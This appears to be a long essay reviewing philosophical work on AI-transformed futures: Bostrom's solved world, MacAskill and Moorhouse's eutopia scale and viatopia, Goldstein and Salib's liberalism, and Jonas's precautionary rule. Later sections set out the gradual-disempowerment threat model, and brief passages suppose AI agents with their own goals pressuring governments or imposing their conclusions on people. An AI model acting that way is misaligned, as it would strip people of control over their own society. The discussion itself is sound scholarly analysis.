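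Subtraction can also mislead, because some things are valuable for themselves only when somebody needs them. Nobody can be brave in a world without danger, but it doesn't follow that we admire courage only because it keeps people safe. Suppose Ruth nurses Sam when he is ill. Apart from its medical effect, her nursing has a value of 10 if he has nobody else, but only 2 if a machine would have nursed him anyway. In the solved world we would see only the 2, and might wrongly conclude that the other 8 had been a practical benefit.

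Another difficulty is that we can detect these values only through our own reactions, which we acquired under scarcity. Bostrom recognises that our goals depend on our present situation, so a very different life can seem to belong to somebody else. Bayesian Investor's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024) criticises him for focusing on people much like himself, academics in rich Western countries, whose values are mostly adaptations to recent conditions.

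Bostrom's examples on Clearer Thinking suggest that people have been bad at predicting what they would want once they had plenty. Medieval peasants dreamed of a land of endless feasting, but people with full fridges now suffer from boredom. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that later generations would be four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. Bostrom estimates that we work perhaps 25% less. We have spent most of our gains on consumption, often to outdo the neighbours.

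The reversal test, in which Ruth is born in the solved world and offered ours, helps a little here. In our world, Sam would need her because he might otherwise go hungry, and hardly any parent would accept the offer. This suggests that we don't value being needed enough to risk a child's safety for it, though Ruth might also refuse partly out of habit. An extreme case can therefore limit how much weight a value could reasonably have, even if it can't show exactly how much we give it.

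A comparison of finished worlds also ignores how people reach them. Nozick asked in 1989 whether we would be indifferent between two lives with the same total happiness, one rising and one falling. He thought most of us would prefer the rising life, even if it contained somewhat less happiness. Bostrom seems to agree that the path matters. The Independent quotes his advice to ask "What is the optimal trajectory?" rather than which state is best. People born at maximum happiness can't rise any further, which gives a society some reason to approach a solved world gradually, but not a good reason to delay curing diseases that are killing people now.

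### Animals and machines in the solved world

Davis complains in Arena Magazine that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare in such a world. She thinks this is odd, because people who could redesign themselves wouldn't stay recognisably human for long, and most of the inhabitants would probably be new kinds of being, including conscious machines. Bostrom says on the podcast that he set aside the ethics of digital minds in the book, along with the problems of controlling and governing AI, to ask what comes afterwards.

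Authors may hold such things fixed, but doing so affects the answer. If Sam's nanny is conscious, Ruth's leisure depends on somebody else's labour, and the nanny may care who raises him. Digital minds with a great capacity for welfare might also have stronger claims than Ruth to the resources she lives on. Even if Bostrom is right that humans could live well in a solved world, it could still be a bad society.

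Bostrom considers other animals in a footnote, which Bayesian Investor quotes. He imagines a technologically advanced civilisation that arrives on Earth and wants above all to preserve its ecosystem, especially its human predators, "the psychopath killers, the fascist goons, the despotic death squads". The visitors think it would be a tragedy if a monoculture of healthy, happy people living in peace replaced all this natural diversity. Bostrom calls their attitude "appallingly callous" and means the example as an argument against preserving wild nature as it is, with all its killing.

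Williams's visitors provoke the opposite complaint, since they want to improve us and his resisters don't want them to. A reader can consistently object to both groups, because people hunted by a death squad want somebody to stop it, while the resisters never asked to be managed. It is harder to know what animals would accept. A gazelle presumably wants to escape from the lion, but it can't tell us whether it would like to live in a managed park. The lion also has to kill to survive, whereas a murderer does not.

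The example works well against the view that nature's variety justifies letting animals suffer. It is much weaker against people who leave predators alone because they expect interference to do more harm than good. In a solved world that expectation would probably be false, since people would know how to feed lions without gazelles being killed. Anyone who still wanted to preserve the hunt would need a reason they would also accept if the visitors gave it.

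## Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia and the liberal reply

Bostrom asked whether people could live well in a solved world. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, ask how close such a world would come to the best that humanity could achieve. They argue that a future full of happy, free and rich people might achieve only a small fraction of what was possible, and that those people might never notice.

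Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of futures on a scale where extinction, with no morally valuable successors, is 0 and the *best feasible future* is 1. The best feasible future is the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. They place it at the 99.99th percentile, so a well-informed observer would give only a 1 in 10,000 chance that things turn out better. A *near-best* future, which they also call a eutopia, achieves at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and a *mostly-great* future achieves at least 50%.

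Moorhouse and MacAskill place other futures on this scale by comparing them with gambles. If a guaranteed pleasant future would be exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 0.3. So anyone who says a future is less than half as good as the best must also think that a coin toss between the best and extinction is better than getting that future for certain. They admit that this is hard to believe of a future that seems wonderful.

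### Two points or seventy-two

In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) uses the scale to compare preventing catastrophes that would destroy nearly all value, such as extinction or an AI takeover, with improving the futures in which humanity survives. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, achieves on average 10% of what it could. These numbers are close to his own views.

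| Change | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Remove all risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Make every surviving future the best feasible | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |
| Improve surviving futures slightly | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 2 points |

If survival is 80% likely and survivors can expect to achieve 10% of the value of a perfect future, perfecting the future would gain 36 times as much as removing the risk to survival. If survival were 95% likely and survivors achieved 5%, it would gain 361 times as much. But if survival were 80% likely and survivors could expect to achieve 90%, removing the risk would gain 18 points and perfecting the future only 8. Perfecting the future gains more whenever the survival figure is higher than the value figure, so the comparison depends heavily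 on the 10% estimate.

The comparison is between two complete solutions, neither of which exists. Raising the value of surviving futures by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point, but it may be far more than eight times as hard. MacAskill regards this possible difference in difficulty as the strongest argument against his position. He claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

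### A hundred billion happy people

The low figure for surviving futures needs a defence, because many people would expect a rich and peaceful future to be nearly as good as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe such a future, which they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere, and all are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war. Science advances safely, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little.

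This society would do well by almost any internal standard, since its members get most of what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill judge it by an external standard and find several areas where a serious flaw could go unnoticed.

A happy society could still fall far short of its potential by having the wrong population size. A flourishing galaxy could contain billions of times as much value as a flourishing solar system, but people who are already happy have little reason to want a galaxy. Theories of population also disagree about what kind of growth would be good. Suppose a society can support either 100 people with a well-being of 10 each or 1,000 people with a well-being of 2 each. On the *total view*, which adds up everyone's well-being, the larger population is better, by 2,000 to 1,000. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value if its well-being is above some positive level and subtracts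 value if it is below. If that level is 3, the smaller population scores 700 and the larger one scores −1,000. A society that followed the wrong theory could lose most of the available value, or even create negative value, without making anyone unhappy.

The treatment of digital minds could be another hidden flaw, because no policy is safe on every reasonable view. If people own these minds as they now own software, the minds might live much worse lives than they could have had, even if they don't suffer. Owning them might be wrong even if they are contented, as critics of willing servitude think. But if the minds had full rights, their copies could soon outvote humans, which would be bad if human values have special importance, as some people think.

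Disagreement about well-being causes similar trouble. People who disagree about Nozick's experience machine usually give the same practical advice today, because health and education tend to promote knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure. A civilisation that could design minds would have to choose which of these goods to promote. It might lose almost everything of value by filling the world with blissful machines that know nothing and love nobody. But if only pleasure matters, a civilisation of scholars and friends wastes resources that could have run those machines.

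Finally, people would have to divide up space. If the first to arrive can keep whatever they claim, a few people or companies may end up with nearly everything. Equal shares would give many galaxies to people who have no use for them or would use them to do harm. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of space as it is, while other people would think it an enormous waste to leave barren rock unused.

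Moorhouse and MacAskill support their case with history. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, cruel punishments or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Many people now think that today's world contains a catastrophe, but they disagree about what it is. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, socialists to inequality, and critics of animal farming to tens of billions of miserable animals. These views conflict and may not all be right, but they make it rash to assume that the inhabitants of common-sense utopia would recognise their own mistakes.

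### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Common-sense utopia could then lose most of its value through one serious flaw or many small ones. If ten factors each reach 0.9, their product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If nine are perfect and one is 0.1, the product is 0.1. If value were instead the average of the ten factors, these futures would score 0.9 and 0.91. A flaw in one factor would then remove at most a tenth of the possible value, so common-sense utopia could have several flaws and still be mostly great.

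In the simplest version of their model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average product is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. Only about six futures in a thousand reach half the value of the one at the 99.99th percentile. They compare this to a person who has money, friends and a good job but also severe depression, a single problem that can bring a life much closer to the average than to the best.

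The comparison is apt, but the model makes two strong assumptions. One is that a complete failure in any one area reduces the future's value to that of extinction. This is plausible for happiness, since a world in which nobody feels anything good may be worth nothing. It is much less plausible for variety, since a planet of happy, free people who all live in much the same way is surely better than a dead one. If a total lack of variety only halved the future's value, getting variety wrong would do far less harm.

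The model also treats the factors as independent. If a society has an even chance of dealing well with each of five issues, and those chances are independent, it has a one in 32 chance of dealing well with all five. But a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population too. If success on one issue always came with success on the others, the chance would be one in two. The actual chance must lie somewhere between these figures, but nobody knows where.

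### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill have a more general argument that doesn't rely on this model. They call a moral view *fussy* if very few futures (they suggest under 1%) would be mostly great by its standards, assuming that people try no harder than they do now to bring about whatever is best. They call a view *easygoing* if many futures would satisfy it. They argue that nearly all plausible views are fussy.

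Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible views that place no upper limit on value are *linear*, so that twice the resources can produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Filling every galaxy with pleasant lives wouldn't be enough either, because the best uses of energy and matter may be vastly better than typical ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the best experiences already seem far better than ordinary ones. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

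Linear views imply that a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. Few people can accept this. An obvious way to avoid it is to hold that value has an upper limit, which a modest civilisation could approach.

A view with a limit on value is easygoing only if the limit applies to the value of humanity's own contribution. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, the view is linear in practice. There may be countless alien civilisations, so humanity can probably change only a tiny part of the total, and any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch.

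Even then, it matters how the view combines good and bad. Suppose that *n* star systems full of good lives have a value of *n*/(1 + *n*), which can never exceed 1, and that *n* star systems full of misery have the same value with a minus sign. A common-sense utopia around one star then has a value of ½. Now suppose that humanity settles all 10²² stars within reach, and that all of them flourish except one, where there is only misery. The good is worth almost 1 and the bad is worth −½, so the total is just under ½. This future isn't mostly great, even though only one star in 10²² has gone wrong.

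Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the formula avoids this result. The misery then cancels out one flourishing star, and the future scores almost 1. On this easygoing view, if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out a vast number of happy galaxies, the future would score 0, the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one more star would raise the score to ½. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible that so small a change could make so much difference, and conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be right.

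Moorhouse and MacAskill show that it's hard to state an easygoing view precisely. But every candidate theory, fussy or easygoing, has at least one consequence that most people would reject. One fussy view ranks nearly certain extinction above utopia, and another implies that a single bad star can spoil a universe. Easygoing views may be only a small share of the possible theories, but the theories aren't all equally probable. A reader can reasonably be more confident that common-sense utopia would be a great success than that any of these theories is correct.

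Nor is there an agreed way to act when we don't know which view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe option** | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| **Bold option** | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider several ways of putting different moral theories on a common scale. On one, the safe option is clearly better and the bold one is far worse than extinction. On another, the bold option is much better. They draw no firm conclusion about which to choose. That seems right, but it means their measure can't yet guide such a choice.

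### Objections to the scale

Some problems come from the scale itself. Its top is set at a percentile, which sensibly keeps an extremely unlikely paradise from making every other future look worthless. But the choice of percentile can change how a future is classified. In the five-factor model, the future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48 and the one at the 99.99th scores 0.64. A future that scores 0.30 achieves 63% of the first and 47% of the second, so the same future, with the same lives in it, is mostly great by one benchmark and not by the other.

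The scale also assumes that, for any two futures, either one is better or they are equally good. In a note to the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "a very substantive assumption". Someone comparing a quiet world of monasteries with a noisy one of scientists and explorers might reasonably think that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. If many comparisons are like this, futures can't all be ranked on a scale from 0 to 1.

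The gambles may also mislead people who feel it would be monstrous to stake everyone's life on a chance of something better. In another note, they reply that you can think a gamble would be the better thing to *happen* and still think it wrong to *choose* it on other people's behalf. This is a fair reply, but it makes the scale harder to use. Our reactions to gambles with other people's lives partly reflect our views about who may take such risks, so they are a poor guide to how good the outcomes are.

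Accurate numbers can still mislead. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse worries about a "missing mood". A future with a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best one sounds barren, yet its joy and freedom would all be real, and it could be far better than today's world.

The essay compares the search for a near-best future to a voyage to a small island. One reader in the thread, citing Gerald Gaus's doubts about pursuing ideals, pictures society as a ship already crossing better and worse waters, and would rather improve the ship. The reader accepts that the island is small. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also think humanity will probably miss it, so it may be wiser to look for very good waters that are easier to reach.

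### Viatopia

MacAskill's next proposal is closer to this reader's view than the island might suggest. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), he recommends aiming for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The name means "by way of this place". Likewise, people lost in the wilderness know it helps to climb to higher ground and look around, even if they don't know where they should end up.

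Rawls used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that there are also *societal primary goods*, which help a society whatever its goals. His examples are material abundance, scientific and technological ability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. It should keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

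MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it. He thinks their record is bad because later generations have found one supposed ideal after another abhorrent. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended *piecemeal engineering*, dealing with the most urgent problems one at a time without a grand plan. MacAskill compares this to a computer program that searches for high ground by always taking a small step uphill, a method that would stop at the top of the nearest hill even if there were a mountain across the valley.

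MacAskill sees much merit in piecemeal engineering but thinks it can't guide us through the arrival of superintelligence, because many huge problems would come at once and we would need some way to rank them. For example, we might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and safer first. Someone who only tackles the most urgent problem might choose the cures and damage the long-term future.

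In a comment on the essay, a reader, Simon, asks when the two approaches would recommend different things. Ownership of distant galaxies may be one example. It harms nobody today, so a piecemeal reformer could leave it until later, while a viatopian would want rules before anyone made a claim. But a reformer who looked a few decades ahead would want those rules too. Charbel Raphael suggests combining the approaches, with viatopia as a shared aim and a "protopia budget" for solving urgent problems one by one.

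The societal primary goods are less neutral than they sound. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on some religious and conservative views, technological progress could destroy virtuous ways of life. A society that wanted to remain devout and simple might be worse off with material abundance. Readers also questioned the steering conditions. Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they can't simply arrange for the better ones to win. David Mathers asked why we should be any better at describing viatopia than utopia.

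The best answer to Mathers is that we often know something will be useful before we know what we will use it for. A teenager who hasn't chosen a career can still benefit from learning to read. This answer defends the list of goods, but not the formal definition. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), a version of the essay with notes, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Nobody can check whether a society meets this threshold without some idea of how good the best outcome would be, and viatopia was supposed to let us postpone that question.

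The formal and informal definitions can also conflict. A society certain to achieve exactly 50% would count as a viatopia under the formal definition but not the informal one, because it would have no chance of a near-best future and so wouldn't be on track for one.

### Institutions instead of end states

In *Liberalism Forever*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that choosing good institutions may matter more than imagining good end states. They defend the more familiar arrangements of liberalism, by which they mean markets governed by democracy. They think these should manage the far future too, including one with superintelligent machines and settled galaxies.

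Others had made related arguments. The Crooked Timber post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* complained that MacAskill showed no interest in institutions in his earlier book. In *The freedom of future people*, Schmidt (2023) argued that freedom should be a central long-term goal. Goldstein and Salib defend liberal institutions mainly by pointing to their results.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw that industry was pushing down wages and concentrating wealth but wrongly predicted a crisis that only a new kind of society could resolve. In liberal countries, economic growth and the welfare state made workers much richer, in ways that nobody could have planned. The comparison is a useful warning against projecting one trend forward while assuming that nobody will respond. But it is a single case, and the owners of nineteenth-century factories still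 needed workers.

Goldstein and Salib go beyond analogy by checking whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would still hold under advanced AI. Markets reveal what people know but can't easily put into words. A tenant may not know how much she would pay for a quieter flat until she sees one at a certain price. A powerful AI planner could process more information than any human, but it would still need some way to get this knowledge from people.

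Democracy gives rulers a reason to provide things that benefit everyone. Suppose a ruler has 100 units to spend in a country of 100 people. If he needs only two supporters to stay in power, he can give them 50 each. If he needs 51, he can give them only about 2 each, so he would win more support by spending the money on a road worth 5 to everybody. Democracy also lets people correct mistakes. Voters needn't know which policy is best as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the government. Goldstein and Salib concede that the argument that democracy usefully pools voters' opinions will probably weaken, because there is less to gain from pooling if individual predictions become very accurate.

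Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same approach to space. Rockefeller and Carnegie took early control of oil and steel, yet neither of their companies dominates those markets today. Trade moves resources to people who can use them better, high prices encourage substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. This argument is weaker for galaxies, because Standard Oil had to obey a government stronger than itself, while a company that held distant star systems might be out of any government's reach. They also note that solar systems may be easier to defend than to attack.

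Simon had suggested that markets without serious failures would maximise social welfare. In the comments on viatopia, the philosopher Toby Ord replied that this doesn't follow from economists' theorems. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can gain without someone else losing, and that can be true even if one person is rich and billions are poor. Markets can reach a good outcome if governments first redistribute wealth, but then the outcome may be good mostly because of the redistribution. Simon agreed that redistribution was important, and Goldstein and Salib include taxes and transfers in their liberalism.

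A deeper difficulty is that Goldstein and Salib's institutions respond to the wishes of people who can buy and vote. Common-sense utopia already satisfies those wishes, and its members don't notice its supposed flaws. Voters who think everything is going well have no reason to remove the government. People who were never born can't vote for a larger population, and digital minds have no say unless the law gives them one. Goldstein and Salib also grant that economists define welfare in terms of preferences, so an efficient market might still do badly if what matters is pleasure or friendship.

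They reply that other institutions might be no better at noticing such flaws, which is a strong point. Liberalism may achieve only 10% of what is possible, they say, but it is still the best choice if nothing else would achieve as much. Falling short of an ideal that nobody knows how to reach doesn't count against it.

They also accept that liberal institutions would need major changes. To stop rapidly copied AIs from dominating elections, a constitution could limit their share of the vote, restrict copying, or require random variation in the political views of new copies. Some of these rules would have to be hard to repeal. But if humans wrote them before any AI could vote, the AIs might fairly call that lock-in, in which one group's values or institutions become fixed for a long time.

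Liberalism may also have stronger rivals in future. In Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, an interview about the paper, Goldstein and Salib discuss how AI could make autocracy more competitive. A ruler whose officials and soldiers were loyal machines might not need even two human supporters, and would then have no reason to build the road. Goldstein and Salib also respond to the related fear that people will gradually lose influence as machines replace their labour. Their reply relies largely on voters demanding redistribution, so it works only if democracy survives.

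### A certain 45% or a small chance of 50%

Goldstein and Salib call viatopia "faint-heartedly" liberal, meaning that it sounds liberal in the abstract but could be illiberal in practice. They illustrate this with a choice between two strategies. In the first, a small group with good morals seizes power and ends democracy. This has a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the maximum, which counts as a viatopia. The second keeps markets and democracy and is certain to produce a society worth 45% of the maximum, too low to count as one.

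Seizing power has an expected value of 0.2 × 50% = 10%, compared with 45% for the liberal strategy. But only seizing power offers any chance of a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which strategy a viatopian should prefer.

The example shows why nobody should treat viatopia as a threshold and simply maximise the chance of crossing it. A viatopian would then have to back the coup, which would be absurd. But MacAskill doesn't seem to use the threshold in this way. He defines viatopia in terms of expected value, and a society that has just chosen the coup has an expected value of 10%, so it is much further from being a viatopia than the liberal one. He and Moorhouse also say that there is "nothing magical" about the 50% mark for a mostly-great future, since going from 10% to 20% is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%. The example therefore doesn't defeat viatopia as a direction in which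 to move.

This defence makes viatopia less distinctive as a goal. If expected value decides every case, the threshold never affects the choice, and "aim for viatopia" means little more than "choose whatever is best in expectation". Only the list of societal primary goods remains distinctive, as a rough guide to what usually helps.

The example also assumes that a failed coup leaves nothing of value. If it left the liberal society intact, the coup's expected value would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 45% = 46%, slightly more than the liberal strategy's 45%. But the coup would break even only if failure left a society worth at least 43.75%, and failed coups usually do some damage.

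Goldstein and Salib have a similar problem, because they too recommend whatever institutions are likely to produce the most value. If the group had a 95% chance of success, the coup would be worth 47.5% even if failure left nothing, and by their standard it would be the better choice. They could reply that nobody should ever be so confident about a coup, which is true of every coup we know of. Someone who thinks it would be wrong to abolish democracy even for a better result needs a side constraint, and neither expected-value argument includes one. MacAskill leaves room for something like one, because he counts a society's whole history as part of its outcome. A person could therefore hold that no future imposed by a dictator, however benevolent, is near-best.

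### Stopping to think

Before he wrote about viatopia, MacAskill joined Ord in proposing a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what the most flourishing society would be. In a 2022 book, he wrote that it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a liberal society could do so. Liberal economies grow, and growth changes the society that is supposed to be reflecting. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. Holding society steady would require blocking even modest growth, and perhaps banning AI development and space settlement. If reflection just means that people keep arguing about what is valuable and changing their minds, liberal societies have done that for centuries, and it isn't clear what the proposal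 adds.

The objection is strongest against a pause that lasts for centuries. MacAskill now says reflection may not take long, because superintelligent machines could do much of the thinking. An economy growing at 3% a year expands by only 16% in five years, though one growing at 30% would nearly quadruple. A pause could also cover only irreversible steps, so that people could go on building houses and curing diseases while they postponed claims to other stars. That would be less illiberal than stopping growth, but somebody would still have to prevent every company and country from launching a starship.

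If machines do the thinking, people also have to decide what to do with the answer. Suppose an AI reflects for the equivalent of a million years in an afternoon and concludes that humanity should adopt a way of life that almost everyone finds repellent. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal. Goldstein and Salib would let the AI publish its case and argue for it like anyone else, but they suspect it would persuade few people. If the AI were right, a liberal society would then miss the best future despite having been told how to reach it. But its members would have no reliable way to tell a correct answer from a persuasive mistake, which is a good reason not to give any adviser, human or artificial, the power to impose its answer.

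## Gradual disempowerment and Jonas's rule of fearing the worst

Markets and democracies serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, vote and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a dystopia in which this dependence ends. Companies, governments and ordinary people replace human workers, officials and even friends with cheaper or better machines, one decision at a time, until humans can no longer influence what happens to them. This can happen without a coup or AI systems plotting against their makers, even if each system follows its instructions exactly.

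Kulveit and colleagues call an institution *aligned* to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence institutions implicitly, because institutions depend on human labour and thought and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because we have never seen a society without it. If machines did the work, institutions would have less need to look after people, and explicit influence would weaken too, since a strike only threatens an employer who needs the strikers.

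### An economy without workers

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. The economy consists largely of people making things for other people. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas gain by supplying it, and because you earn money by doing something useful yourself.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sums to do. AI may eventually do both, leaving displaced workers with no more complex job to move into. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals. People would also stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, which would make them more dependent on the machines. In one simple model Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse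 before machines can do everything, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

People might grow richer while losing influence, which the paper calls *relative disempowerment*. Suppose people and machine-run firms each control an income of 100. People's income grows by 2% a year and the firms' by 20%. After twenty years people have 149 and the firms have 3,834, so people's share has fallen from half to less than 4%. Most of the economy would then serve purposes unrelated to people.

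In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet their basic needs. The people in this example have half as much income again as before, but if the firms' demand for land and energy tripled the price of food and heating, they could buy only half as much of each, even though entertainment might be almost free.

### Culture and the state

The account of culture relies on an analogy with evolution. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to spread them. A harmful custom can last a long time, but one that ruins its community tends to disappear with that community. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed most of culture, an ideology could survive however much it harmed people.

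The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, so the example shows only that machines can help a cultural pattern spread.

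A human culture could also flourish while losing its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Police officers may also refuse to shoot protesters. By replacing these people, machines could remove both protections, and they could detect a revolt before it began. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft new laws and explain existing ones. Governments would have strong reasons to allow these changes, because a country that kept humans in charge of its defence might fall behind its rivals.

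The closest existing case is the *rentier state*, which gets its revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens' work. Its rulers can ignore most citizens and use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

### How a rescue can make things worse

A healthy institution can correct a failing one, as when governments regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can also corrupt each other. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same.

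Protecting people from disempowerment in one area may only shift it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People's basic needs are met, but they now depend on the state's payments, while the state no longer needs their taxes. This shifts power from the people to the state. If the state instead protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains control over what they read. Giving voters more direct power would restrain the state, but it would also make it easier for anyone who could manipulate voters to capture the state.

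Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that it could end in human extinction because keeping people alive takes substantial resources. But extinction would also require that nobody with resources wanted to keep people alive. In Shulman and Bostrom's bargain, 0.01% of a vastly richer economy was enough to make humans rich. People are much more likely to lose influence than to starve, though without influence they couldn't insist on their 0.01%.

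### Voters, owners and oil

Goldstein and Salib think this story leaves out how democracies respond to trouble. If AI displaced only a few workers, the majority could ignore them, but if it displaced most people, the majority would demand redistribution to avoid starving. A state can redistribute any share of income. In the example above, a tax that gave people half of the total would make them half of the market again, and firms would go on producing what people wanted.

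They also dispute the comparison with oil states. Beblawi, whose theory of rentier states both sides cite, counted a state as rentier only if its rent came from abroad and only a small part of the population helped produce it. He wrote that even a substantial internal rent "is not sufficient". A Gulf state owns its oil and needs few citizens to extract and sell it, whereas taxes on AI would come from domestic businesses owned by citizens. If the owners refused to pay or threatened to halt production, the state would lose revenue, as it does when workers strike today. Norway shows that a state with great oil wealth can stay responsive when it depends on voters and on private companies' help.

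Goldstein and Salib are right about Beblawi's theory, but the number of people a state needs seems more important than whether its income comes from abroad. If ten people own all the AI, the state only has to keep those ten people happy. Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution would spread ownership more widely. They add that if one company owned everything, voters could easily seize it because its owners would be so few.

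These replies conflict. If voters can easily seize the machines, the owners have little power over the state. A state that had seized the machines would own the source of its income, like a Gulf state, so only elections would keep it responsive. Giving every citizen shares that the government couldn't cancel would be safer than either nationalising AI or relying on a monthly payment.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that wages must collapse. Some customers may prefer human workers, and wages could even rise as machines became more capable, unless the machines ran short of resources that humans also need to live. They don't predict which will happen, and they call for more detailed models.

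On revolt, they point out that new technology may arm citizens as well as help governments watch them. A government's AI agents might also have goals of their own and, if they were poor, might want redistribution too. This is weak reassurance, because AI agents strong enough to force a government to share its wealth would not have to make it share with humans.

Each side relies on several premises about what happens during the transition:

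| | What Kulveit and colleagues need | What Goldstein and Salib need |
|---|---|---|
| **Elections** | They lose their force once the state can manage without people | They keep deciding who governs |
| **Voters** | AI-driven culture can mislead them or divide them | They recognise the danger and act together |
| **Ownership of AI** | A few people, the state or the machines themselves control it | Citizens own it, or can take it over by law |
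| **Taxation** | Owners can block or escape high taxes, or the state gains power by distributing the money | The state can collect the taxes and still has to answer to the public |

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies another premise, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment might instead cause unrest that slows its progress. That would give voters more time, though unrest could also persuade a frightened government to automate its police sooner.

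Goldstein and Salib have the better argument about a democracy that acts early, because a parliament that still depends on its voters can spread ownership and keep humans in command of the police. Their argument is much weaker if voters wait until they are poor and the state no longer needs them. It also deals mainly with the economy and the state, so it doesn't show whether AI-driven culture could stop voters from acting in time.

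### Doom before bliss

People might be wrong to rely on Goldstein and Salib's forecast even if it is probably right. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that the frightening predictions about a powerful technology deserve more weight when predictions conflict. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes his rule of giving "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss".

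Jonas would have us fear the worst because so much is at stake and because technology now affects the distant future, far beyond what we can predict. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, stresses that many of these effects are also irreversible. We cannot undo an extinction, but we can usually still introduce a useful invention after wrongly delaying it.

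Jonas also thought that some bets are wrong whatever the odds, and that no action may ever put at risk "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". A gambler's right to stake her own savings doesn't entitle her to stake everybody's future, especially when most of those affected are not yet born. Unborn people can't bargain with us or punish us. Hume would have concluded that justice doesn't apply to beings so powerless, but Jonas thought that having power over others is what makes us responsible for them.

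*On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, uses his rule to answer two objections. A sceptic says that we can't have a duty to avoid an action unless we are certain that it would end humanity. The dissertation replies that no possible gain compares with that loss, so uncertainty is a reason for caution. An optimist says that people have predicted disaster since at least Malthus, and that new technology has always prevented it. The dissertation replies that it would be reckless to rely on new technology arriving in time again.

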